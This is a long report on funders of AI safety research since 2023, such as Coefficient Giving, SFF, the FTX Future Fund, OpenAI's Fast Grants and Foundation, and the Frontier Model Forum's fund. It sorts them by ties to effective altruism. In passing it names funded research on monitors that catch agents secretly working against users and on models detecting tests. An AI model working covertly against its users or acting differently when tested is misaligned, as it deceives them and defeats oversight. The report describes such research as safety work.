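# Funders of AI safety research outside effective altruism since 2023

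## Who paid for AI safety research before 2023, and what counts as effective-altruist money

AI safety research is work to understand and prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The harm might come from systems pursuing goals their makers never intended (misalignment), from people using capable systems to hurt others (misuse), or from humans losing the ability to correct or switch off the systems they have built. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, is the best-known part of the field. Other researchers study the internal workings of models, test them for dangerous abilities, or work out how to supervise a model that nobody fully trusts. Only some counts of AI safety funding include policy research and training programmes, so totals for the same year can differ a lot.

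AI companies, government institutes, universities and nonprofits all do AI safety research. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay their own safety teams out of revenue and investment, and government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute have their own budgets. Some nonprofits, such as Redwood Research in Berkeley, do little besides safety research. A nonprofit that gives its findings away has almost nothing to sell, and a professor whose university pays her salary still has to find money for students and computing time. Both often can't do the research without a grant.

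Until 2023, most grants for AI safety research came from a few donors in or close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. EA took up AI risk early, when few other donors would fund work on it.

### The funders of the early years

Early spending on AI safety was small. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a central charity in the effective altruism movement, put all AI safety spending in 2017 at about $9 million. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice within the movement, put effective altruism's own spending at about $40 million for 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, guessed between $10 million and $50 million for 2020. These figures are rough, cover different things, and all come from inside the movement. They are also far below the single $160 million grant that the field's largest funder announced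 in July 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest kept by the grants platform Manifund.

That funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). An early profile in The Chronicle of Philanthropy described the couple as organising their foundation to adopt the principles of effective altruism.

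Open Philanthropy's AI grants were few and large. The median was about $257,000 and the mean about $1.67 million, because a handful of big commitments made up most of the money. In 2021, it promised $11 million over five years to a centre for AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley. Its annual totals fluctuate because a single commitment can pay for several years of work. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) gives $336 million as the funder's total for alignment-focused safety research. That cumulative total extends past 2022 and is roughly an eighth of what Open Philanthropy had given to all causes by then.

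Jaan Tallinn was the other large long-term donor. In *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, Hsu describes him as a founding engineer of Skype who co-founded two institutes concerned with existential risk and invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. Since 2019 he has given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started with about $2 million that came originally from his own donations. SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects and evaluates applications and makes recommendations to donors, who decide where their money goes.

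Tallinn picks a group of recommenders to evaluate applications to SFF. For each applicant, each recommender enters the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the value of an extra dollar changes between those points. Software then takes the recommenders in turn, each time assigning $1,000 to the applicant with the highest marginal value based on that recommender's entries, until the money runs out. An applicant can therefore receive money if one recommender rates it highly, even if the others do not. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) named Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb as funders of the late 2021 round and gave an expected total of $8 million to $12 million in grants. The recommenders allocated $9.6 million.

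People who needed less money applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2022) reported in *Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund granted about $2.08 million to 34 grantees in the second half of 2021, an average of about $61,000 each. The fund accepted 54% of the applications that passed a first screening. Grantees were often individuals, such as people retraining or spending a year on independent research.

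The LTFF was not fully independent of the bigger funders. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022, and Oliver Habryka, who helped run the LTFF, was also a recommender in the SFF's 2021 round. An applicant rejected by one fund could apply to another, but some of the same people might evaluate the application.

Some money came from other donors. In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), one of the two institutes Tallinn co-founded. In 2021, an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave $15.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment nonprofit. *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced the first fellowships funded by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. An outside panel of 25 academics picked eight doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher from almost 100 applicants. Most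 of this was one-off giving by wealthy individuals, so researchers could not plan careers around it.

### The FTX Future Fund

For nine months in 2022, it looked as though AI safety research would no longer be short of money. The FTX Future Fund opened that February as part of the philanthropic arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money. The fund's staff included William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and Nick Beckstead, previously of Open Philanthropy. According to Fortune (2022), the fund planned to give at least $100 million and possibly $1 billion in its first year, and said it had awarded $160 million by 1 September.

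By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million across many causes. Of these, 76, worth about $20 million, concerned AI. In about four months, the fund had put half as much into AI as 80,000 Hours estimated the whole movement had spent on AI safety in 2019.

The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each for recommending grants. It screened their recommendations mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours. Sixty of its 76 AI grants came from these recommendations. A separate open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund supported 69 of them.

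FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor." A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

*Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that projects with university links had received more than $13 million from the fund across all subjects, including AI, and that at least 20 researchers at leading universities had each won over $100,000. Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on a $158,000 grant, but none of the money had arrived by November. His fees were about £27,000 a year. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding, and he left on 1 February.

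People who had already received their grants might have to return them, because American bankruptcy law allows a court to claw back payments that a firm made in the 90 days before it filed. Howcroft spoke to a lawyer whom about a dozen recipients had approached, with grants of between $100,000 and $2 million. None of the recipients he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April 2023. Some institutions returned grants without waiting for a demand. The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K* reported that the University of Toronto was giving back its grant in full.

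The Future Fund is an extreme case, since few donors turn out to be frauds. But even honest donors can lose the money behind their commitments, and the safety field relied on very few fortunes.

### Sorting funders by origin

Whether the field still relies on effective altruism depends on whose money counts as effective-altruist. A funder's use of the label is a poor guide. SFF has no formal tie to the movement, the person who ran it in 2021 did not consider himself an effective altruist, and its recommenders that year included an outspoken critic of EA. Yet more than half of the $9.6 million went to organisations that advertised EA ties in the titles of their applications.

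A funder's name does not always reflect its origin, for several reasons. EA is a moral outlook as well as a network, and a donor can fear a catastrophe from AI without accepting EA's view of how to do the most good. The label also probably became more damaging to a funder's reputation after FTX. Other motives are commercial. When Open Philanthropy renamed itself, Coefficient Giving (2025) presented the new name as part of a shift from working mainly with one philanthropic partner to advising many. It also changed its name because journalists had mistaken Open Philanthropy for a part of OpenAI. Its staff said at the time that nothing about its relationship with EA would change.

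It is better to classify funders by origin. A funder is **EA-rooted** if people from effective altruism founded it, supply most of its money or are its chief advisers, whatever it calls itself today. It is an **outside** funder if its money and leadership come from elsewhere, such as a government, an AI company or a general science foundation. If the public evidence is inconclusive, the funder is **unclear**, and a fair total counts it once as EA-rooted and once as outside. This gives a range instead of a single percentage, which would hide the uncertainty.

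Under this rule, Coefficient Giving, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund are clearly EA-rooted, and the British government is an outside funder. Other funders are harder to classify.

Tallinn is the most consequential of the borderline cases, because reclassifying him would change every figure for the early years. He made his fortune in technology and had his own reasons for worrying about AI. But the classification also depends on who advises a funder, and the 2021 recommenders largely thought in EA terms, even when they rejected the label. The case became easier in 2026, when Moskovitz joined SFF's main round as a second funder. Manifund puts his share at $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that SFF recommended. SFF and Tallinn's giving through it therefore belong with the EA-rooted funders, though a reader who sees Tallinn as a lone donor with eccentric tastes could reasonably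 object, at least for the years before 2026.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, founded it in 2023, and it says it has raised more than $30 million. It is unclear whether this counts as effective-altruist money, because AISTOF has published no list of its donors and Zhang's career in asset management is little evidence of who they are.

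Halcyon Futures, which incubates and funds new organisations in AI safety and security, is also hard to classify. Its founder, Mike McCormick, was a partner at a venture capital firm managing more than $1 billion before he turned to AI security in 2022, according to his profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. That background points away from EA, but it doesn't settle the question without a list of Halcyon's donors.

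Astralis Foundation, by contrast, leans towards EA-rooted, though its classification remains unclear. It is a British not-for-profit with a Swedish sister foundation, and it says that well over a dozen donors support it, with none dominant. Its president, Vilhelm Skoglund, has a page among the team at Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors with roots in EA. That page also describes him as chief executive of a family office, a firm that manages a rich family's money. His presence at both organisations is good evidence that they are connected, but weak evidence about Astralis's donors. The classification affects the totals because Astralis planned to move around $100 million in 2026, several times AISTOF's estimated giving for 2025.

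The last case is the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, set up its parent foundation with his sister Lisa in 2023 and committed €50 million over three to seven years in September 2026. The money is his, and Lisa manages the foundation. Its visible links to EA are weak. It shares some grantees with EA funders, and a quotation from Beckers appears on Astralis's homepage. On present evidence GTR is an outside funder, though its classification would change if its main advisers turned out to come from the movement.

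AI companies also count as outside funders, even where their staff have EA backgrounds, because their grants come from customers' and investors' money. The distinction is not entirely clear, since Tallinn was an early investor in two of these companies.

### Three ways to depend on a donor

Some observers attribute the West's lead over China in frontier AI safety work to effective altruism's people and money. If they are right, the work could be more fragile than its present size suggests, so it matters whether it now has other support. There is decent evidence that effective altruists were involved. *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, describes many in the company's safety camp as early adherents of the movement. But their involvement doesn't show that the work wouldn't have happened without them, and it isn't evidence about China. The claim about money is easier to test once we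 define "dependence", which could mean at least three things.

Effective-altruist funders appear to have provided nearly all the money for AI safety around 2023 if companies' own safety teams are excluded, and to have been the largest of several sources if those teams are counted. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture cost their employers something like $32 million a year around that time, according to a rough estimate based on headcount, which ranged from $19 million to $54 million.

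A funder's importance also depends on what would stop without its money. A funder with a small share can still be the only one paying for a given person or organisation, as Kettnaker discovered, and one with a large share may matter less than it appears if others would step in. General operating support, which an organisation may spend on salaries and rent as it sees fit, is harder to replace than money for a single experiment, because most new donors want to fund specific projects.

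EA may also influence the agenda for research it doesn't fund. AlgorithmWatch, which is critical of the attention that long-term AI risk receives, argues that stories about superintelligence already influence where resources go. Its examples are Open Philanthropy's grants, an OpenAI grant programme and the Alignment Project, a fund that the British government's AI Security Institute backs together with companies and philanthropists. Of these, only Open Philanthropy's grants come from an EA-rooted funder. If AlgorithmWatch is right, a government can pay for research on problems that people in the movement helped to define, and EA's share of the money could fall a long way while researchers kept working on the questions it chose.

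## OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the OpenAI Foundation

In December 2023, thirteen months after FTX went bankrupt, OpenAI partnered with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, to offer $10 million in grants for outside research on how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The offer came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike had led since that summer.

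Five months later, OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team. Grants for outside safety work are now supposed to come mainly from the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that controls the company. It has promised far more than the Fast Grants offered, but little is public about what it has done for safety research so far.

### The Fast Grants

Developers commonly train chatbots to behave well through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The method needs judges who can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's announcement of the programme, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, gives the example of a superhuman model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably judge safe or unsafe to run. OpenAI thought superintelligence might arrive within ten years.

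Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply instead for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI told students it generally hoped to pay the computing money directly to them, so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it. It promised all applicants a decision within four weeks of the deadline.

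Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI especially wanted people who had never worked on it. This openness to newcomers was probably the most useful thing about the programme. Computer scientists who had never heard of the Long-Term Future Fund knew of OpenAI, and the smallest Fast Grant was larger than that fund's average grant two years earlier. The programme still had a link to effective altruism. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the first contributor listed on OpenAI's announcement, had resigned from the FTX Future Fund with the rest of its team the year before.

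OpenAI listed three research directions ahead of the others. Researchers studying weak-to-strong generalization test whether a strong model can learn the right behaviour from a weaker supervisor, as humans would be if they supervised a system smarter than themselves. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and OpenAI suggested they might use this to build a lie detector for AI. Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help people check other AI systems' work on tasks too complex for people to judge alone. OpenAI also invited work on several other topics, such as whether the reasoning a model writes down is the reasoning it uses.

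All of this is technical research, so an AI policy think tank, or a training programme that needed money for running costs such as rent, would have needed another funder.

OpenAI asked winners for only a short email every quarter and expected them to make their results public when the grant ended. It offered them a Slack workspace shared with other winners and OpenAI researchers, and planned to arrange office hours. The results would therefore appear in the winners' own papers and code, which makes it hard to judge what the programme as a whole achieved.

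The announcement includes no target number of awards and no breakdown of the cost between OpenAI and Schmidt. At the advertised sizes, $10 million would cover 100 of the smallest grants, 66 student fellowships or five of the largest grants. Schmidt's side reportedly supplied at least half of the money, while OpenAI ran and publicised the programme. If so, OpenAI contributed $5 million or less. Both funders are outside EA, so the split matters more for judging OpenAI's generosity than for measuring EA's share.

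Tax records offer a partial check. OpenAI's nonprofit made 22 grants worth $7.6 million in 2024, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc*, a summary of its filings. The year matches the Fast Grants, and the average of about $346,000 is plausible for them. But the total doesn't separate them from the nonprofit's other giving, and Schmidt or OpenAI's commercial arm may have paid some winners directly.

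Applications closed on 18 February 2024, according to the grants database Granted AI, so applicants should have had answers by mid-March. In May, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded their team. OpenAI and Schmidt could still pay the grants they had already awarded. But the people who had designed the programme no longer worked together, and a student who won a one-year fellowship in March still had ten months left. The promised contact with OpenAI's researchers was probably less useful after that.

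OpenAI had hoped to continue the fellowship "if this goes well", but no second round seems to have followed. The company has since given $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The AI Security Institute oversees the choice of projects there. The Fast Grants were a modest source of money. Even if OpenAI and Schmidt spent the full amount, the total was less than a quarter of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023 alone, and a researcher whose grant ran out could not apply for another.

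### A charity that owns a quarter of OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit subsidiary, which became one of the most valuable start-ups in the world. When OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, the commercial side became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter). The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a stake of about 26%.

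At the end of 2024, the nonprofit had net assets of $14.0 million, according to the OpenAI Foundation's tax return. A year later it had about $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. The total consisted of $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which relays a New York Times report on the newer filing.

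Almost none of this is cash. The Foundation has to sell shares, borrow against them or receive money from the company before it can pay a grantee, and OpenAI's shares do not yet trade on a stock exchange. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reports that the company filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public, which should eventually make the shares easier to sell. Like the FTX Future Fund, the Foundation depends on the fortunes of one company, but it has far more assets to draw on. Giving away $1 billion would use about 0.6% of its assets at their end-of-2025 value.

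The Foundation has committed $25 billion, around 15% of those assets, to health and what it calls AI resilience. It had set no timetable when it made its first grants in December 2025, and in June 2026 Zaremba, who runs the AI resilience programme, still spoke only of "the years ahead". It also has not said how much of the $25 billion will go to each cause. Its board can largely decide how fast to spend the money, because the Foundation is not classed as a private foundation. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year, which in this case would be over $8 billion.

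In March 2026, board chair Taylor (2026) wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in disease research, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes.

### What "AI resilience" covers

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba compared AI with fire and electricity, which caused terrible accidents until societies developed fire brigades, building codes, insulated wires and independent testing laboratories. He wrote that the early OpenAI team had believed a good outcome depended primarily on solving the technical alignment problem. He still considers that work critical, but now calls it "only one part of the puzzle".

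The programme therefore has four parts. Under *AI model safety*, the Foundation plans to support independent testing, industry standards, and basic research on interpreting, aligning and controlling models. Its work on *bio-resilience* aims to keep dangerous expertise and materials away from attackers, detect outbreaks early and improve defences such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. *Cyber-resilience* money would mostly help organisations that cannot afford strong AI-based defences. The Foundation wants to start its work on AI's effects on *young people* with independent research on learning, development and human connection.

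Only the first of these is clearly AI safety research. Some of the biosecurity work could qualify, such as a study of whether a model helps amateurs make a pathogen, because preventing misuse is part of the field. But Zaremba wants to prioritise defences that work against any pathogen, and an air filter works equally well whether or not AI helped cause the outbreak. Similarly, patching a hospital's computers protects them whether or not an attacker uses AI. This work may be an excellent use of money, perhaps better than another interpretability paper, but it does not replace a grant to an alignment lab.

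The programme's best-known figure comes from Zaremba, who wrote in June 2026 that the Foundation was working to finalise more than $130 million in AI resilience grants and would name the recipients soon. That sum covers all four parts of the programme, and the Foundation has not published how it is split. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, more than three times the whole budget of the Fast Grants, but there is no particular reason to expect one.

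### What the Foundation has paid for so far

The Foundation's first grants had little to do with AI risk. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million, nearly all through the People-First AI Fund, which gives unrestricted money to community groups. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) describes one recipient, a group of youth orchestras in Pittsburgh that received $90,000, a tenth of its annual budget, and proposed to explore an app that would match a conductor's comments to rehearsal recordings. Manifund records no AI safety funding from the Foundation that year.

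The community fund has kept growing. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reported $9.5 million in grants, mostly for health projects, on top of the first $40.5 million, and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 nonprofits in October 2026. The Foundation has shown that it can run an open call, since nearly 3,000 organisations applied to the first one and 208 had grants within three months of its launch. It has not offered safety researchers a similar chance, and as of 1 November 2026, Manifund could find no way for them to apply.

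The Foundation has also directed large sums to health and the economy. It announced its first $100 million for disease research in April 2026. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million in additional funding for scientific datasets, such as measurements of how the body absorbs small molecules. The Foundation has also made an initial commitment of $250 million to prepare for AI's effects on jobs and incomes. Zaremba treats those effects as part of the wider resilience agenda, though the Foundation handles them in a separate programme.

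Payments have lagged behind announcements, as they usually do at a new foundation. By late September 2026, the Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to Inside Philanthropy reporting cited by Manifund. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported that by early December it had approved $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million. The Foundation counts approved agreements towards its one-year goal of $1 billion, so it appears to have met that goal more than three months early.

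It is unknown how much of this went to model safety. On 1 November, more than four months after Zaremba said the list of AI resilience grants would come soon, the Foundation had still not published it. At the start of October, its homepage still presented his June essay as the latest news on the subject. In an August recruitment notice, the Foundation listed the detection of biological threats among the efforts it was already supporting, alongside Alzheimer's research and help for civil society, but did not mention research on making models safe. This suggests that funding for biological threat detection may have come before any funding for model safety.

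Manifund nonetheless expects the Foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which would make it one of the largest funders in the field. Manifund bases this estimate on the $130 million for AI resilience and the $1 billion goal for all programmes, so it probably includes a good deal of biosecurity, cybersecurity and work on children. The estimate is a reasonable guess at how much the Foundation might commit to reducing harm from AI in a broad sense. It is more like an upper limit for safety research, and nobody outside the Foundation can yet say how much lower the true figure is.

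### Its staff and its independence

The model safety programme is also short of people. In August 2026, the Foundation was looking for a "founding grantmaker" to find and investigate grants and recommend them to the board. The post, described in OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, was still open in November. The Foundation was further ahead in biosecurity, where Dan Wattendorf had become head in July, but in mid-year it was still searching for an executive director. A small team can approve a few very large grants, but it cannot easily replace the hundreds of smaller ones that help people enter the field.

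Until the programme has a permanent head, its grantmaker will report to Lennart Heim, the director of AI Resources. Heim's team plans to offer in-kind support, such as access to models and computing time, and to study when this helps a grantee more than cash would. The duties in the OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources* include managing the relationship with OpenAI's commercial arm, which would supply some of that access. A nonprofit that tests OpenAI's models could therefore rely on the company for its tools and on the company's shares for its grant.

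Two of the Foundation's recruits come from other funders covered in this report. Jacob Trefethen, who leads its life sciences work, oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving. Inside Philanthropy notes that he described that work in the language of effective altruism. According to Fortune (2026), that movement "has sometimes clashed with OpenAI's vision for artificial intelligence."

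Michael Belinsky led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, the Schmidts' science foundation, until he left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. It isn't clear what job he took there. He had earlier worked in mainstream philanthropy. According to SCAI's conference profile, *Michael BELINSKY* (2025), he advised foundations at the consultancy Bridgespan and co-founded Instiglio, where he led the design of India's first development impact bond, a contract that ties payment for a social programme to its results.

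These moves do not make the Foundation EA-rooted. Its money comes from OpenAI's shares, its chair is a technology executive, and a co-founder of OpenAI runs the resilience programme. Trefethen is the clearest link to effective altruism, and he works on health. Belinsky's move is evidence that a new funder hires from existing ones, which is to be expected because so few people have run a safety grants programme. Stronger evidence of a tie to effective altruism would be if the Foundation's model safety grants went mostly to organisations that Coefficient Giving already supports. The grants would then make those organisations less dependent on one donor, but would do little to widen the range of research that gets funded. Without a list of recipients, we cannot check where the grants went.

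It is harder to say whether the Foundation is independent of OpenAI than whether it is independent of EA. It describes itself as a separate nonprofit that operates independently, but its board, which includes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, makes the final decisions on grants. In June 2026, every director except Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also had a vote on the company's board. In September, the Foundation appointed a second director without a vote on the company's board, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He and Kolter both serve on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. They are the two directors best able to judge alignment research proposals, but the other directors can outvote them.

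## The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund and other company money

OpenAI had offered money to outside safety researchers before the Fast Grants. In October 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the AI Safety Fund, which would pay independent researchers to test the most capable AI models. The fund began with over $10 million and has made two rounds of grants. It has announced no grants since December 2025 and appears to be winding down.

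Other companies have since made their own offers, including computing time that the chipmaker Nvidia values at $250 million. The AI Safety Fund is still the best test of company money because its founders tried to address the obvious objection that AI companies would be choosing and paying the people who study their products.

### An industry body and its fund

The four companies had set up the Frontier Model Forum earlier in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The Forum writes guidance on managing severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and its members use it to share information about threats. It is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

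The Forum falls under the US tax category for trade associations, although its *Our mission* states that it does not lobby. Its members fund it through fees and appoint its board. Most board members listed in the 2025 annual report work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy.

The AI Safety Fund had donors besides the companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists two American foundations, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, along with Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. Later lists replace Schmidt with his foundation, Schmidt Sciences. The Forum gives only a combined total for all donors, "over $10 million" at the launch and $12 million in the 2025 annual report.

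Tallinn, a donor with roots in EA, was therefore among the fund's donors from the start. The fund still counts as an outside funder because AI companies founded it and their industry body now runs it. Without a breakdown, nobody can say how much of the $12 million should count as EA money, but the sum is too small to change the overall picture of the field's funding.

The companies also had a political reason to create the fund. Earlier in 2023, they had promised the White House to make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws in their systems, and the Forum called the fund an important part of keeping that promise. This helps explain the fund's narrow purpose, mainly to pay for evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully.

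### Two rounds of grants

The companies appointed an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, to run the fund. The institute had help from an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience.

For its first round, in April 2024, the fund invited particular researchers to apply instead of holding an open call, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Twelve recipients shared $4 million, an average of about $333,000 each. They worked on tests for biological risks, ways to deal with other dangerous capabilities, and methods for spotting deceptive behaviour by AI systems. They could study only models that companies had already deployed.

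The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes new tests that came from two of the early grants. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote 322 questions that combine text with images, such as original micrographs, to test whether a model can give practical help when an experiment with a virus goes wrong. The questions are available to company safety teams, regulators and academics. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, arranged by the steps an attacker would have to take. In late 2025, the prompts were still waiting for a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

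The second round, open to anyone eligible, began in November 2024 with two public requests for proposals (RFPs). The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project and planned for eight to ten projects across biosecurity and cybersecurity combined. Its suggested topics included ways to make a model forget dangerous biological knowledge, and safeguards that still work after someone modifies a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity asked for "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

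The AI Safety Fund issued a further call on 16 December. Its *RFP* (2024) offered up to $500,000 for work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and also covered methods for identifying AI-generated media. Applicants had until 31 January.

All three calls limited projects to one year. Reviewers were to judge each proposal's likely impact and feasibility, the team's qualifications, and its plans for getting feedback from other researchers and sharing the results. Academic labs, nonprofits, independent researchers and some companies could apply, and a newcomer with a well-defined project had a chance. But the fund had no student fellowships like OpenAI's, and a request for $50,000 to try out an idea would have been below the advertised range for biosecurity and cybersecurity.

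In June 2025, while the applicants were still waiting, Meridian announced that it would close. The Forum took over the fund, awarded the grants in November and announced them on 11 December. Biosecurity and cybersecurity applicants had waited about ten months since their January deadline, whereas OpenAI had promised Fast Grants applicants an answer within four weeks. Academics are used to slow funders, but a small nonprofit can't easily keep a team together for ten months without knowing whether it can pay them. The delay also hurt the research, because companies had replaced many of the models applicants had planned to test.

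Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. They shared more than $5.2 million, an average of about $473,000. The projects fall roughly into three areas:

- **Biology.** The California Institute of Technology is working on AI that detects certain protein-like biological threats, and the British company Faculty AI on automated red teaming. FutureHouse is writing benchmarks for AI that designs experiments. SecureBio won a second grant, to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would help someone cause large-scale harm.
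- **Cybersecurity.** Morgan State University is comparing people's performance with and without AI tools. The University of Illinois is assessing the risks from agents that can operate a computer. Nemesys also won a second grant, for a benchmark and an uplift study.
- **Agents and model behaviour.** Apollo Research, a British safety nonprofit, is building monitors that try to catch an agent secretly working against its users by looking only at its outward behaviour. The Institute for Decentralized AI is studying oversight of networks of agents, and FAR.AI is measuring what it calls the "safety-adversary gap" in language models. The University of Toronto, which had earlier returned its FTX grant, is studying how punishment affects groups of interacting models.

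Some recipients, such as Apollo and FAR.AI, were already well established in AI safety. Others, such as Morgan State, a historically Black university in Baltimore, are less common choices for safety grants. At least two of the 11 had already received money from the fund, so the second round added at most nine new organisations.

### Is the fund closing?

The two rounds total about $9.2 million. If the fund raised $12 million, it had at most $2.8 million left before administrative costs, enough for five or six more grants of the second round's average size. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". Manifund interprets this as a sign that the fund is winding down. It had found no grantees or news from the fund in 2026.

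The silence alone is weak evidence, since about twenty months passed between the announcements of the first and second rounds. But other signs point the same way. An early version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page invited researchers to register their interest in future rounds, and by August 2026 the Forum had dropped the invitation. The Forum also published other news during the silence, including an update on information-sharing in February 2026. Amazon and Meta never appeared on the list of donors after they joined the Forum. The companies could still refill the fund, but they have given no public sign that they will.

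The companies still pay for outside research. The Forum also funds some work directly, including a laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. The study compares how often novices complete a multi-step biological procedure when some have help from a leading AI model and others have only the internet. OpenAI later gave $7.5 million to the British government's Alignment Project, more than half the size of the AI Safety Fund. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI said that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe and that it wanted to support ideas from outside the leading labs.

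### Offers from Nvidia and Mercor

In October 2026, Nvidia pledged computing time for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said that AI's abilities and safety had to improve together, according to trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026). The pledge is worth about $50 million a year for five years, mainly for academic labs, according to The News International (2026).

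According to Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026), researchers will use the computing through British cloud companies that work with Nvidia. Oxford, University College London and Imperial College are among the beneficiaries. When Nvidia announced the pledge, it had not explained how it would divide the computing among the labs, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026).

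A month earlier, Mercor, which supplies AI developers with human experts to help train their models, had committed $5 million to safety research. Manifund reports that the awards can cover researchers' hours, the cost of using commercial models, conference travel and time from experts on Mercor's platform. The topics include misalignment, interpretability, and models' ability to detect when they are being tested. Researchers can apply at any time but must be based in the United States or Britain, and the money goes to their institution. Small start-ups can also apply, unless they sell AI training data, as Mercor does.

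### Why donated computing does not add up with cash

Nvidia's pledge is about twenty times the size of the AI Safety Fund if we take both figures at face value. But EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that researchers will get computing capacity and no grant payments. The donor usually sets the dollar value of in-kind support like this.

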